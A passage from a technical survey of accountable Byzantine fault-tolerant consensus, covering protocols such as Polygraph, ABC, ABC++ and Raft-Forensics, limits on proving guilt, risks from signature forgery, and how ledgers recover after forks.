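1. Everyone broadcasts an estimate. A participant repeats a value once it has received it from t+1 participants, and accepts it as a candidate once it has received it from 2t+1.
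2. Everyone signs and broadcasts an "echo" of its candidates. If the round's coordinator has sent one of those values, the participant echoes only that one.
3. Each participant waits for n − t echoes. If they all contain the same single value, it adopts that value. Otherwise it adopts the round's default, which is 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds.

A participant decides when all n − t echoes contain only the default value, so the group can decide 1 only in odd rounds and 0 only in even rounds. This rule limits how far back the evidence of a fork can be.

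Suppose A decides 1 in round 3. Its certificate consists of five signed echoes from round 3 that contain only 1. F can decide 0 in round 4 only after receiving estimates of 0, and participants ignore any estimate that lacks a valid justification. Since 0 was not the default in round 3, the only valid justification is a set of five signed echoes from that round that contain only 0. At least three firms therefore appear in both sets and have equivocated.

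F might also decide 0 later, say in round 6. In that case it went through round 5 without deciding 1, so it must have accepted 0 as a candidate there. An estimate of 0 in round 5 must carry a justification from round 4, which is a copy of the justification from round 3 because 0 is the default in round 4. F therefore holds the same incriminating echoes, however late it decides.

When A decides, it broadcasts its certificate. The first time a participant finds that a certificate conflicts with a justification it holds, it sends that justification to everyone. Every honest participant eventually has both sets of signatures and can identify the culprits without questioning them.

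Participants in a ledger need to agree on payments rather than on 0 or 1. Each participant broadcasts a proposal, and the group holds a separate 0-or-1 vote on each one. The winner is the first proposal, in a fixed order, whose vote ends in 1. But a cheat could send different proposals to different participants, who would then agree on whose proposal won but not on what it contained. Polygraph therefore requires signed echoes for the proposals as well, so that a conflict there also exposes t+1 participants.

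The protocol sends O(κn⁴) bits, the same order as Civit and colleagues give for PBFT. They tested it in the Red Belly blockchain on up to 80 rented machines in Europe and the United States. Accountability reduced throughput by 10% with 20 machines and by 40% with 80, partly because the low-end machines had to create and check many signatures. With 80 machines, the blockchain still processed more than 10,000 transactions a second. They report only throughput, not how quickly the group would identify culprits after a fork.

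### ABC: confirming the result of any protocol

Polygraph's method depends on the details of DBFT. In 2022, Civit and colleagues introduced ABC, which makes any consensus protocol accountable without changing it. ABC adds a confirmation stage at the end:

1. The participants run the consensus protocol, but do not yet treat its result as final.
2. Each participant signs a confirmation of its result and sends it to everyone. An honest participant confirms only one result.
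3. A participant that receives n − t confirmations of its own result accepts it as final. It combines them into a short certificate and broadcasts this.
4. If it then receives short certificates for two different results, it broadcasts the full set of signed confirmations for its own. Anyone with two conflicting full sets can see which participants signed both, and there are always at least t+1 of them.

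The short certificate is a threshold signature, which saves space but doesn't necessarily identify its signers. It is also unsafe as evidence, because its secret keys may leak once more than t participants are faulty. ABC therefore uses it only to detect disagreement, and proves guilt with the ordinary signature that each confirmation also carries.

The confirmation stage removes the need to compare votes from different views, which was the main difficulty in the previous section. A fork can now happen only if enough participants sign two different confirmations, whatever happened earlier. The confirmation stage also stops some attacks altogether. In the attack on PBFT, A accepts X. Suppose the other three honest firms, B, F and G, all accept Y. Even with help from the three cheats, C, D and E, A can collect only four confirmations of X, one too few to treat it as final. A is stuck, but the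 ledger does not fork. To cause a fork, the cheats would have to divide the four honest firms evenly and sign confirmations for both sides.

When at most t participants are faulty, ABC adds two rounds in which every participant sends a message to every other, which takes O(n²) communication. Every consensus protocol in this setting already needs at least that much in the worst case, so adding ABC doesn't change the order of a protocol's worst-case communication.

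Disagreement requires more communication, because the participants must forward O(n³) signed confirmations. Civit and colleagues prove that no accountable protocol of this kind can achieve a lower order of growth. After a fork, an honest participant on one side cannot tell which participants on the other side are honest. Any of them might be honest and receiving messages from nobody else, so the participant has to send each one enough signed messages to prove t+1 others guilty. In the proof, t participants each send at least t+1 messages to each of t − 1 others. For a group of 100, where t = 33, the total is at least 33 × 34 × 32, or about 36,000 forwarded messages.

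### Messages that carry their causes

ABC works only when all honest participants must reach the same result. In looser tasks such as k-set agreement, where honest participants may finish with up to k different values, two different results do not prove that anyone has cheated. In *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues developed a transformation that also covers these tasks.

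A participant commits an omission fault by failing to send a required message, and a commission fault by sending a message that an honest participant would not have sent. Without a known limit on delivery times, only commission faults can prove guilt, because an apparent omission could be a delay. If a protocol guarantees safety with up to t faulty participants, then whenever safety fails, at least t+1 participants have committed commission faults. Suppose that at most t had done so. We could then replace every other faulty participant with an honest one on a slow connection, and no honest participant would notice the difference. The protocol would have failed with at most t faulty participants, which contradicts its guarantee. This argument does not apply to Algorand, which assumes a known limit on delivery times.

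Commission faults come in two kinds. Equivocation means sending two signed messages that no honest participant could have sent in the same run. Evasion means sending a message without having received the messages that would permit it, as D and E did when they voted improperly in HotStuff-null.

A protocol can expose evasion by requiring each message to include the messages that permitted it. Suppose that a message from r allows p to write to q, and p's message allows q to write to s. Then q must attach p's message to its own, and p must sign its message and r's together. Otherwise, q could forward p's message without r's and make p look guilty. But in a long execution, these chains of attachments become very long.

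The transformation keeps the idea but avoids the chains. Each participant broadcasts every message to the whole group, with a sequence number and the messages it has received since its last broadcast. Recipients replay the sender's protocol to check that it should have sent the message, and act on it only after it passes and they have validated all the messages it cites. PeerReview replays a log after the event, but here everyone replays a message before relying on it, so evasion has no effect on honest participants. A cheating participant can then break safety only by signing two different messages with the same sequence number, and the two signatures prove its guilt.

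The broadcast that provides this generality multiplies the protocol's communication by O(n²), a factor on the order of 10,000 for a group of 100, and triples message delays. It also exposes every participant's inputs to the rest of the group, so it suits only applications that don't need privacy.

### ABC++: random committees for very large groups

Ethereum has about a million validators. If each of them sent a confirmation to all the others, as ABC requires, a single decision would take about a trillion messages. In ABC++, Civit and colleagues replace both of ABC's extra rounds with ones that rely on randomness and need fewer messages.

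The first replacement is the "ratifier". Each participant privately draws a lottery ticket with a verifiable random function, which lets winners prove that they won and stops anyone from predicting another participant's draw. The winners form a committee of expected size λ, and only they sign confirmations. Everyone else accepts a result after receiving matching confirmations from about two thirds of the committee.

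In ABC++, every decision must pass through one designated round with one committee, so two conflicting certificates must share roughly a third of the committee's members. This avoids the problem that random committees caused in HotStuff.

The second replacement, the "propagator", spreads the certificates. A participant sends its certificate to a few randomly chosen others, which check it and pass it on in the same way. Normally all certificates support the same result, so a participant forwards only the first one it receives. If it later receives a valid certificate for a different result, it broadcasts both certificates.

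Each certificate has to prove that its signers won the lottery. Otherwise, cheats who had not won could form separate groups and flood the network with conflicting certificates that share no signers and so incriminate nobody.

The propagator has two settings. In one, each participant sends on the order of λ messages, and the number of rounds needed for detection grows logarithmically with the number of participants. In the other, detection takes two rounds, and each participant sends on the order of √(nλ) messages. With a million participants and λ = 1,582, that is about 40,000 messages instead of a million. The ratifier adds one round before the decision, and the propagator adds none in either setting. For protocols like HotStuff, a 2025 design by Gong, Camilo and colleagues avoids the ratifier's extra round but sends much more data.

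The savings come with weaker guarantees. Civit and colleagues give an example with λ = 1,582 and 1,000 signatures per certificate, in which a fork proves at least 101 participants guilty, with a probability of failure of about one in a trillion. With ABC, a fork in a group of a million would prove at least 333,334 guilty. The example also assumes that at least 80% of participants are honest in normal operation, rather than the usual two thirds.

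ABC++ also assumes a slower attacker than ABC does. ABC remains secure even if the attacker can take over participants at any moment and delete messages they have just sent. ABC++ lets the attacker choose its victims during the run, but assumes it cannot take over a participant until that participant has received a message already on its way and had a chance to forward it. Some fixed share of the group must also stay honest for the proof to reach everyone, although this share can be as low as 1%.

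Civit and colleagues implemented certificate handling and timed it on a 2021 laptop. Checking a certificate with 1,000 signers took 49 milliseconds. Assembling one took 45 milliseconds if the participant checked the slow-to-verify signatures together at the end, but 647 milliseconds if it checked each on arrival. They did not run the whole protocol across a network, so they have no throughput figure to compare with Polygraph's. The conference reviewers noted that the design mainly benefits large groups, since its overhead becomes quadratic again in small ones.

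The proof that ABC++ produces identifies the keys that signed conflicting confirmations. It would not expose a thief who transfers an asset with its owner's stolen key, because the transfer causes no fork and accountable consensus would record it as valid. Gramoli (2025), one of the designers, therefore promises too much in suggesting that ABC++ could protect ownership records for physical assets so that a hacker who steals property cannot escape identification.

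| Design | Works with | Communication in normal operation | Faults it allows for | Culprits proved after a fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerReview | any deterministic protocol | grows with n² if it must catch every fault | any number, if an honest machine audits each one | those that cannot withhold the evidence |
| Polygraph | a modified DBFT | O(κn⁴) bits in total | any number | t+1 |
| ABC | any consensus protocol | adds O(n²) | any number | t+1 |
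| General transformation | any deterministic protocol | multiplied by O(n²) | any number | t+1 |
| ABC++ | any consensus protocol | adds less than O(n²) | all but a fixed share of the group | up to about a third of a committee |

### Raft-Forensics: protocols built only for crashes

Many organisations run protocols that tolerate crashed machines but not dishonest ones, because they trust their own machines. A common example is Raft, in which a majority elects a leader for each numbered term, and an entry becomes final when a majority has stored it. A group of seven can survive three crashes, but a single dishonest member may be enough to make it finalise conflicting entries. Suppose A, B and C vote for one leader, E, F and G vote for another in the same term, and D votes for both. Each candidate then has four votes and becomes leader. The two leaders can propose conflicting entries, and D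 can store both, giving each entry the majority it needs to become final.

*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds accountability to such protocols. Its version of Raft, Raft-Forensics, guarantees proof against at least one culprit. The guarantee covers only one because two majorities of four out of seven may share only one member. In the example that member is D, whose two signed votes prove its guilt.

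## What the evidence cannot show

Proof of guilt depends on the messages that participants signed and on when others received them, so it has limits that no forensic procedure can remove. Theorems establish some of these limits, including how early guilt can be proved, whether a ledger can keep running when participants go offline, and whether anyone can be blamed for staying silent. Other limits concern the link between a signature and whoever made it, and better engineering can ease those.

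### Proof comes after the damage

Civit and colleagues prove that, under partial synchrony, a group cannot rely on halting to avoid forks when too many participants misbehave. If a protocol reaches consensus whenever fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, it cannot also guarantee agreement when more are faulty, even if it is allowed to stop making progress in that case.

This is again because participants don't know which case they are in. When C, D and E split the seven firms by voting twice, A and B receive the same messages they would if C, D and E were honest and F and G had crashed. The protocol must still reach a decision when two firms have crashed, so A and B cannot halt.

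The evidence cannot always identify a culprit before a disagreement occurs. Suppose one honest participant has accepted X and another will accept Y in its next step. Civit and colleagues call a verification procedure "swift" if it can always find at least one culprit from the second participant's records before that step. They prove that no swift procedure exists once a third of the participants may be faulty. For example, just before F accepts the second payment, its records contain votes from C, D, E, F and G and nothing from A or B. F would hold the same records if A and B had crashed and everyone else were honest, so identifying C as a culprit from those records would sometimes convict an honest firm.

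Guilt can be proved only once someone has records from both sides of the fork, and under partial synchrony there is no deadline for that. A merchant who relies on one side's ledger may ship the goods before anyone can prove the fork. For a large payment, the merchant can wait and compare certificates with other participants. This helps against an attacker who can slow a connection for a few minutes, but no fixed wait is long enough for every delay the model allows.

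### Ledgers that run while participants are offline

The protocols described so far have a known number of participants and stop if too few of them vote. Bitcoin has no such minimum. Its participants, called miners, add blocks to the longest chain they know of, and users treat a block as final once enough later blocks follow it. Bitcoin has kept running even as the computing power behind it has varied over many orders of magnitude.

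Neu, Tas and Tse (2021), in *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets*, study a model in which honest participants may be offline, or "asleep", without the others knowing. They prove that no protocol in this model can guarantee both that the ledger keeps growing despite some share of faulty participants and that it is accountable, meaning that a fork will expose some share of them. The result holds even though every participant has a known signing key and messages arrive within a known time, so it does not depend on anonymity like that of Bitcoin's miners.

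Suppose 100 participants run a longest-chain ledger and half of them are faulty. The honest 50 build a chain as usual, while the faulty 50 pretend to be offline and secretly build a conflicting one. An accomplice then presents the secret chain and claims to be an ordinary user who heard nothing from the honest group. Each chain looks as it would if the other 50 participants had been offline, and nobody has signed blocks on both. A judge who receives the two chains cannot tell which group was pretending, and so cannot convict anyone without risking convicting an honest participant.

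Quorums prevent this because any two of them share members. But a ledger that must keep running however few participants are active cannot require a minimum number of signatures, so two conflicting results may have no signers in common.

Neu and colleagues' remedy is to keep two ledgers. The available ledger is an ordinary longest chain, and the accountable ledger is the part of that chain up to the latest checkpoint. An add-on called an accountability gadget creates the checkpoints:

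1. A randomly chosen leader proposes a block that already has several others on top of it.
2. Each participant signs a vote to accept or reject the proposal.
3. An accountable protocol such as HotStuff puts the votes in order, so that everyone counts the same ones.
4. If two thirds of all participants accept, the block becomes a checkpoint, and honest participants will extend only chains that contain it. If a third reject, the group abandons the attempt.

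The available ledger keeps growing as long as fewer than half of the awake participants are faulty, but it can fork if the network splits. The accountable ledger stops growing when too many participants are asleep or cut off, and catches up once they return. If it ever forks, the evidence identifies at least a third of all participants. Users choose which ledger to rely on. Neu and colleagues suggest that a coffee shop might risk a reversed payment to spare its customers a wait, while a car dealer would prefer to wait.

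A prototype ran with 4,100 participants on rented machines in ten regions, for about 42 minutes without an attack and for the same time with a quarter of the participants strategically withholding blocks and refusing to act as leaders. The available ledger grew steadily in both runs, though more slowly under attack, and the accountable ledger caught up at each checkpoint with only small delays. Traffic under attack averaged 78 kilobytes a second per participant, which a home connection can handle. The gadget does not remove the dilemma, because someone could still reverse a payment to a coffee shop before the next checkpoint without leaving proof of guilt.

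### Accountability and network outages

Neu, Tas and Tse later explained the conflict more generally in *Accountable Safety Implies Finality* (2023). They use "finality" to mean that a ledger stays consistent through network outages of any length, as long as at most t participants are faulty. They prove that a protocol must have finality if every fork exposes at least t+1 culprits. This holds even if the designers want accountability only on a perfect network that delivers every message instantly.

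The proof is easiest to follow with four participants, P1 to P4, and t = 1. Suppose that P4 could fork the ledger alone by taking advantage of network delays. In three other worlds, the network is perfect but only one of P1, P2 and P3 is honest, a different one in each. P4 behaves as before. The other two faulty participants follow the protocol, except that they pretend their messages are delayed as in the original world. The ledger forks in the same way, and users see the same messages in all four worlds.

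An accountable protocol would have to convict two participants, including at least one of P1, P2 and P3. But each of these is honest in one of the three worlds. So a protocol that P4 could fork in this way cannot be accountable, even on a perfect network.

The availability dilemma follows from this theorem. A ledger that stays consistent through outages must stop when too many participants are unreachable, because those still connected cannot tell whether the others are offline or running a separate ledger. The earlier limit of n − 2t culprits also follows, through the bound Dwork and colleagues proved in 1988.

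A ledger can stay consistent through a network outage and still fail to recover from it. Neu and colleagues showed this with SyncFin, a protocol in which users accept a block once three of the four participants have signed it. Each participant signs the first block it sees confirmed at a given position and no other there. During an outage, P4 can trick P1 and P2 into signing conflicting blocks and then go silent. P3 can sign only one of the two blocks, so neither ever gets a third signature. The ledger never forks, but it remains stuck after the network recovers.

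### Assigning blame for silence

If C, D and E stall the ledger by staying silent, C can claim that the network lost its votes, and under partial synchrony nobody can disprove this. *Accountable Liveness* proves that no protocol with the usual fault tolerance can solve this problem without a stronger assumption about the network, and shows how strong that assumption must be.

The proposed model lies between a network with a known delivery bound and partial synchrony. Over any sufficiently long period, the network may fail to deliver messages on time for at most a fraction x of the time. If x = 0, messages always arrive on time, and if x = 1, the model is ordinary partial synchrony. The model also allows a deadline for confirming transactions, so that a stall can count as a violation.

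Under these assumptions, a protocol can prove who caused a stall if and only if x is less than 1/2 and fewer than half of the participants are faulty. If the network is unreliable at least half of the time, cheats can make honest participants look silent as often as honest participants can catch the cheats. If at least half of the participants are faulty, they can produce the same evidence against the honest ones as the honest ones can against them. With seven firms, a protocol can therefore assign blame when three are silent, but not when four are. A suitable protocol can prove double voting however unreliable the network is, even if only two participants are honest.

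The method uses a modified version of Tendermint with longer pauses and an extra vote on whether waiting transactions have gone through:

1. Each participant works out which votes it should have received. If A receives a valid proposal and forwards it, then on a working network C should soon have it too. If C's vote doesn't arrive in time and A knows of no valid excuse, A blames C.
2. The participants divide the views into longer blocks of time called super-views. A faulty leader can stall a single view without help, but a super-view is long enough that it will probably include an honest leader.
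3. For each super-view, they list everyone whom a majority blames. If the network was working, the list contains no honest participants. If an honest leader also had a turn and the ledger still stalled, the list contains at least a third of the group.
4. They compare the lists from many super-views and accuse those who appear too often. Signed accusations from a majority then serve as proof of guilt.

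The comparison is necessary because nobody knows when the network was working. Honest participants appear on the lists only when the network is failing. Even so, convicting anyone who appears on more than half of the lists would not be enough, because faulty participants could take turns being silent. Suppose 49 out of 100 participants are faulty and the network works in 60% of super-views. Only 34 need to be silent at a time, so each could be silent in about 42% of all super-views. In the 40% of super-views when the network fails, they could shift the blame onto honest participants.

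To prevent this, the participants first discard the lists that do not fit with the others. When the network is working and an honest leader has had a turn, a stall puts at least n/3 faulty participants on the list. There are fewer than n/2 faulty participants in total, so any two such lists share at least

n/3 + n/3 − n/2 = n/6

names. The participants keep a list only if it has at least n/3 names and overlaps by this much with at least half of the lists. All the reliable lists pass this test, as they make up a majority. An unreliable list can pass only by overlapping with a reliable one, so it must also include at least n/6 faulty participants. The remaining lists therefore contain, on average, at least n/4 faulty participants each. Since fewer than n/2 participants are faulty, at least one of them must appear on more than half of these lists. No honest participant can, because reliable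 lists are still in the majority.

A refined version usually identifies more culprits. In a group of 300 with at most 120 faulty participants and a network that fails at most a fifth of the time, it is guaranteed to identify about 90. With up to 140 faulty participants and a network that fails up to two fifths of the time, that number drops to about 47.

This evidence is weaker than a double signature because it depends on assumptions about the network and the number of faulty participants. If either assumption is wrong, the procedure may convict an honest participant. The procedure also treats a machine that lost power the same way as one that refused to vote. *Accountable Liveness* argues that the network assumption is plausible over periods of tens of hours, since longer internet outages are extremely rare. But proof may not be available until three such periods have passed: one before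 the stall counts as a violation and two for exchanging records and accusations.

Ethereum responds to stalls without trying to prove guilt. If more than a third of the validators stop participating, an "inactivity leak" gradually reduces their deposits, and with them their voting weight, until the active validators hold the two thirds they need. *Accountable Liveness* describes this as a heuristic without clear formal guarantees. An honest validator that is disconnected also loses part of its deposit.

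### Whose hand was on the key

A double signature is valid evidence under any network conditions, but it identifies only a key. Theorems about accountability usually do not separate the key from its owner. In Neu and colleagues' 2021 model, a corrupted participant hands its internal state to the attacker, so the proofs do not distinguish a dishonest owner from a hacked one. The guarantee that no honest participant will be convicted covers only owners whose keys remain secret and whose software works correctly.

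C's two conflicting votes can look the same whether the owner cheated, a thief used the key, a backup machine started while the main one was still running, or a software bug caused the second vote. No procedure that examines only messages can distinguish these cases. If many participants run the same software, a single bug could make more than t honest owners appear to have conspired.

Operators can make these accidents and thefts less likely, for example by keeping the key in a separate device that records every vote and does not sign a conflicting one. Investigators can also examine evidence outside the protocol, such as access logs or the machines themselves. This may show who used the key, but without the certainty of a mathematical proof.

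Some protocols use signatures that make a validator's private key public if the validator signs two blocks at the same position in the ledger. *Bitcoin Staking* (Dong, Tse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such signatures, in which validators of another blockchain lock up bitcoins as a deposit. The system relies on them because Bitcoin can check a signature, but its scripting language is too simple to evaluate evidence of a fork.

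In simplified form, a signature contains the number s = k + ex, where x is the private key, k is a secret number fixed for that position, and e is a number that anyone can calculate from the message and public information. One signature does not reveal x, because k is also unknown. If the validator signs two different messages at that position, the two equations have the same k, and subtracting one from the other gives

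x = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂).

Anyone who has seen the two original signatures can calculate the validator's key and use it to trigger confiscation of the deposit. Those signatures are still evidence of double signing, but later signatures can't be attributed to the validator's owner, because anyone with the key could have made them.

A signature alone cannot establish when it was made. A vote includes a view number, but the holder of an old key can write an old view number on a new vote. Validators can therefore withdraw their deposits and then use their old keys to sign a conflicting version of the past. Users could identify them, but there would be no deposit left to confiscate. Dong and colleagues address this by regularly recording hashes of the blockchain's blocks on Bitcoin, along with the signatures on those blocks. If a conflicting history appears later, users can see that it was not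 on record at the time.

### If signatures can be forged

All proofs of guilt assume that nobody can sign a message without the private key. Polygraph's guarantee that its verification procedure never convicts an honest participant depends on this assumption, and *Accountable Liveness* treats signatures as perfectly secure.

AI systems have recently found weaknesses in several cryptographic schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production systems were affected. According to a blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and is easy to check, because the code recovers private keys and signs any message the tester chooses. An attacker who could recover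 the private keys used in a working ledger could vote in any participant's name.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a separate discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics. The companies reported their findings to the US government and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

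OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their methods or say exactly when they discovered the cryptographic flaws. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the flaws affect the signature schemes that accountable ledgers use.

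If attackers could forge signatures cheaply, an outsider could fork the seven firms' ledger by forging five votes for a conflicting payment, even if every firm was honest. The usual comparison of certificates would then convict at least three innocent firms. A firm that did cheat, such as C, could claim that someone had forged its second vote, and nobody could disprove this from the messages. The firms would have no usable evidence, like users of the PBFT version with MACs. But if forging one signature cost millions of dollars, a double vote over a small payment would still be convincing evidence.

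Forgery would also undermine old evidence. An attacker could sign a conflicting vote for a round that ended years ago, and the forged vote would pass the same checks as one signed at the time. A participant who had been rightly convicted could then claim that the evidence was a recent forgery. Changing to a new signature scheme would protect only future votes.

Before forgery becomes possible, a group can preserve its old evidence by recording a hash of it somewhere an attacker cannot rewrite. This shows that the signatures existed by the time the hash was recorded. But it may be hard to know which dates are early enough, because the companies have not disclosed when they found the weaknesses, and somebody else might have found them earlier.

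Groups can also prepare to replace their signature schemes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has called for a faster transition and argues that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms, rather than on trusting any one of them. An accountable ledger could require each vote to carry two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. Its participants also need to link their new keys to their existing identities, most simply by signing the new key with the old one. They must do this while others still trust the old signatures, because afterwards a forger could register a new key in anyone's name.

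## Excluding proven equivocators and merging forked histories

Even if every signature is sound and guilt is proven, the seven firms still have two ledgers. A and B have recorded one payment as final, and F and G have recorded the other. The culprits, C, D and E, are still members and could split the ledger again in the next round. The honest firms have to remove them, agree on a single list of entries and decide who bears the loss.

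### Why proof is not yet repair

If more than t+1 firms have cheated, the honest firms A and F may have proof against different culprits. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point out that accountability does not by itself produce agreement on a list of culprits. If A and F remove different firms, they will count votes from different groups, whose quorums may not overlap enough to prevent another fork.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2020) argue in *ZLB* that this difference is temporary because the number of culprits is finite, so honest participants who keep exchanging proofs end up with the same list. But nobody can tell when that has happened, and customers keep sending payments in the meantime.

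The firms also have to decide which entries survive. They could restart from the last entry that both sides share. Gong, Camilo and colleagues (2025) object in *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR* that this discards all progress since the fork, which would include payments that nobody disputes.

Some designs let an administrator outside the protocol decide whether to remove members and reverse payments. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that these decisions can move large sums, and that during an attack there may be nobody whose decision every participant would accept. The group then has to vote, even though the fork happened because too many voters were dishonest. Recovery is possible because the honest participants can stop counting the votes of anyone they can prove guilty.

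### How many forks an attacker can cause

A group of 90 participants tolerates 29 faulty ones, so a fork needs at least 30 cheats and produces proof against at least 30. If an attacker controls 49 participants and the others remove 30 of them after the first fork, the attacker still controls 19 of the remaining 60. A second fork would need 20, so the attacker cannot cause one. An attacker that started with 50 would still have 20 and could fork the ledger again.

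In general, the first fork removes a third of the group. An attacker that began with a share ρ now holds ρ − 1/3 of the original group, out of the 2/3 that remain. This is less than a third of the remaining participants if

ρ < 1/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 5/9.

The same calculation for a second fork gives 5/9 + (1/3 × 4/9) = 19/27, or about 70%. But a different limit applies first, at two thirds. If the attacker starts with 60 of the 90 and loses 30, it controls half of the remaining 60, so the honest participants no longer have the majority they need to agree on a repair.

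| Attackers among 90 | Most forks they can cause | Left after first removal | Left after second removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 29 | 0 | – | – |
| 30 to 49 | 1 | at most 19 of 60 | – |
| 50 to 59 | 2 | at most 29 of 60 | at most 9 of 40 |
| 60 or more | no guarantee | – | – |

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can improve on these limits if it also keeps running with up to a third of its members faulty. An attacker with five ninths of the group can always force two forks. An attacker with more than two thirds can defeat any protocol that guarantees both that only recent entries are reversed and that the number of forks stays below a fixed limit, whatever the size of the group.

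A group can prevent forks by larger attackers if it tolerates fewer silent members. If it needs to keep running only while fewer than a fifth of its members are faulty, it can prevent forks by any attacker controlling less than three fifths of the group. By the same formulas, an attacker controlling less than four fifths could cause at most one fork.

### Agreeing on a repair

These limits on repeated forks depend on a second bound on message delivery, Δ*, which Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden introduce. It has to hold only around the time of an attack and during the repair. It can be far longer than the usual delay, and participants may use other channels to meet it. If messages normally arrive within a second, the firms might set Δ* to an hour. The ledger still runs at its usual speed in normal operation, and its ordinary guarantees don't depend on Δ*.

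Each participant treats an entry as "strongly" final once it has been final for 2Δ*, the time a message needs to travel to another participant and back, without sign of a conflict. When A finalises a payment, it passes on the certificate, which reaches F within Δ*. If F already holds a conflicting certificate, F's evidence reaches A within another Δ*. If A receives no such evidence in that time, every honest participant has finalised the same payment.

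When a participant discovers a fork, the repair begins:

1. The participant stops finalising entries and sends everyone a signed copy of its ledger. It then waits 2Δ* to collect the others' copies.
2. The participants take turns as leader in a random order. The leader proposes a list of culprits and a new starting ledger, which must be the longest sequence of entries that more than half of the participants not on the list have in their copies.
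3. The other participants check the proofs of guilt and make sure that the leader has not left out any copy they received from someone not on the list. A proposal needs votes from more than half of the participants not on the list.
4. A participant that sees enough votes waits another 2Δ* in case the leader has signed a second proposal. If no such proposal turns up, it casts a final vote.
5. Once more than half of the remaining participants have cast final votes, they restart the protocol without the culprits.

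The repair never reverses a strongly final entry. Every honest participant had finalised that entry before the repair began, and honest participants are a majority of those not on the list, so the entry must be in the new starting ledger. Any entry the repair reverses had therefore been final for less than 2Δ*. The protocol resubmits all transactions missing from the new starting ledger, so an undisputed payment is only delayed.

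Each leader's turn lasts 8Δ*. If the first leader is honest, the repair takes at most 10Δ*, or ten hours when Δ* is one hour. The culprits still get turns as leader, because the group has not yet agreed to remove them. When just under two thirds of the group is faulty, the first honest leader comes third on average, and the repair may take about 26 hours. The ledger finalises no new payments during the repair.

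A participant can also choose a bound shorter than Δ* for its own decisions. For example, a merchant that trusts its connection might wait 20 minutes instead of two hours, and its payments are safe if messages arrive within ten minutes.

### Why bounded rollback needs a timing assumption

Under partial synchrony alone, no protocol can guarantee that it will reverse only recent entries. Suppose the firms promise never to reverse an entry more than a day old. C, D and E split the ledger while A and B are cut off from F and G, and the connection stays down for two days. Both conflicting payments are then more than a day old, and the firms must reverse at least one of them. A limit of a week or a year would also fail, because partial synchrony allows an outage of any length.

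Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove this by adapting the argument of Dwork and colleagues. The proof also shows that when Δ* is much longer than the time the ledger normally takes to finalise an entry, no protocol can guarantee a limit noticeably shorter than Δ*, so their limit of 2Δ* is at most about twice the best possible.

### Strong commits

Gong and colleagues avoid the second delivery bound by requiring more votes. Their design works with protocols such as HotStuff and Tendermint, in which each block of transactions follows exactly one earlier block. A block becomes final with 2t+1 votes, as usual, and later becomes "strongly committed" if enough participants endorse it.

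A participant endorses a block by voting for it or for any later block that builds on it. After a fork, an honest participant may switch branches, so each vote carries a marker with the height of the latest conflicting block that the participant has voted for. If B votes for a block at height 10 and then moves to another branch, its later votes carry the marker 10 and endorse only blocks above height 10 on the new branch. An honest participant can therefore endorse only one block at each height.

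Suppose the seven firms want to allow for three cheats. The four honest firms can each endorse one of two conflicting blocks, and the three cheats can endorse both, which makes 4 + (2 × 3) = 10 endorsements. Each block could have five, but they cannot both have six, so a strong commit requires six. In the attack by C, D and E, each payment has only five endorsements, so neither is strongly committed. Once the honest firms have removed the three culprits, they need endorsements from only three of the remaining four.

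The general rule covers attackers who control up to about two thirds of the group. Suppose the group started with n participants, wants to tolerate up to f* faulty ones, and has already removed b of those. While more than a third of the remaining participants may be faulty, a strong commit requires ⌈(n + f*)/2⌉ − b + 1 endorsements, where the brackets mean rounding up. Once no more than a third may be faulty, it requires the usual share of about two thirds.

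The participants don't hold a separate vote on whom to remove. A participant that learns of a conflicting branch downloads it, checks it and applies a fixed order of preference:

1. It chooses the branch that has a strongly committed block after the split, if there is one.
2. Otherwise, it chooses the branch that names more culprits.
3. If the branches are still tied, it chooses the one whose first conflicting block came from an earlier round. If the rounds are the same, it compares the hashes of the two blocks.

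The order must be transitive, so a participant that prefers the first branch to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third. Honest participants then end up on the same branch, regardless of which alternatives they hear of first. They record the proofs of guilt in special blocks on that branch and ignore all further messages from the culprits.

The design can use any reliable method of identifying culprits. Gong and colleagues also offer one that works even if all but two participants are faulty. Like the general transformation by Civit and colleagues, it requires participants to number and justify their messages, but it avoids the communication-heavy broadcast. Each participant attaches only the latest set of messages it has received, and others wait until they have accepted the sender's earlier sets. In its general form, the method multiplies the data sent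 by about n instead of n² and adds no rounds of communication. Tendermint's votes already contain most of the required information, so the method adds almost no overhead there.

Gong and colleagues added the recovery procedure to HotStuff and tested it on rented machines in five regions around the world. Without any faults, the modified protocol had the following costs compared with the original:

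| Participants | Throughput | Delay before a transaction is final |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | unchanged | 12.87% longer |
| 30 | 4.30% lower | 8.85% longer |

Another experiment had 19 participants, 12 of them cheats (63%). Each cheat ran as two copies, and communication between honest participants was blocked. The cheats forked the ledger twice, as the 5/9 calculation predicts. Removing seven cheats after the first fork left five among 12 participants, enough to fork it again. During the attack, two honest participants had average delays of 7.07 and 8.05 seconds because they kept waiting for leaders whose messages could not reach them. After the second recovery, their delays fell to 0.77 and 0.76 seconds.

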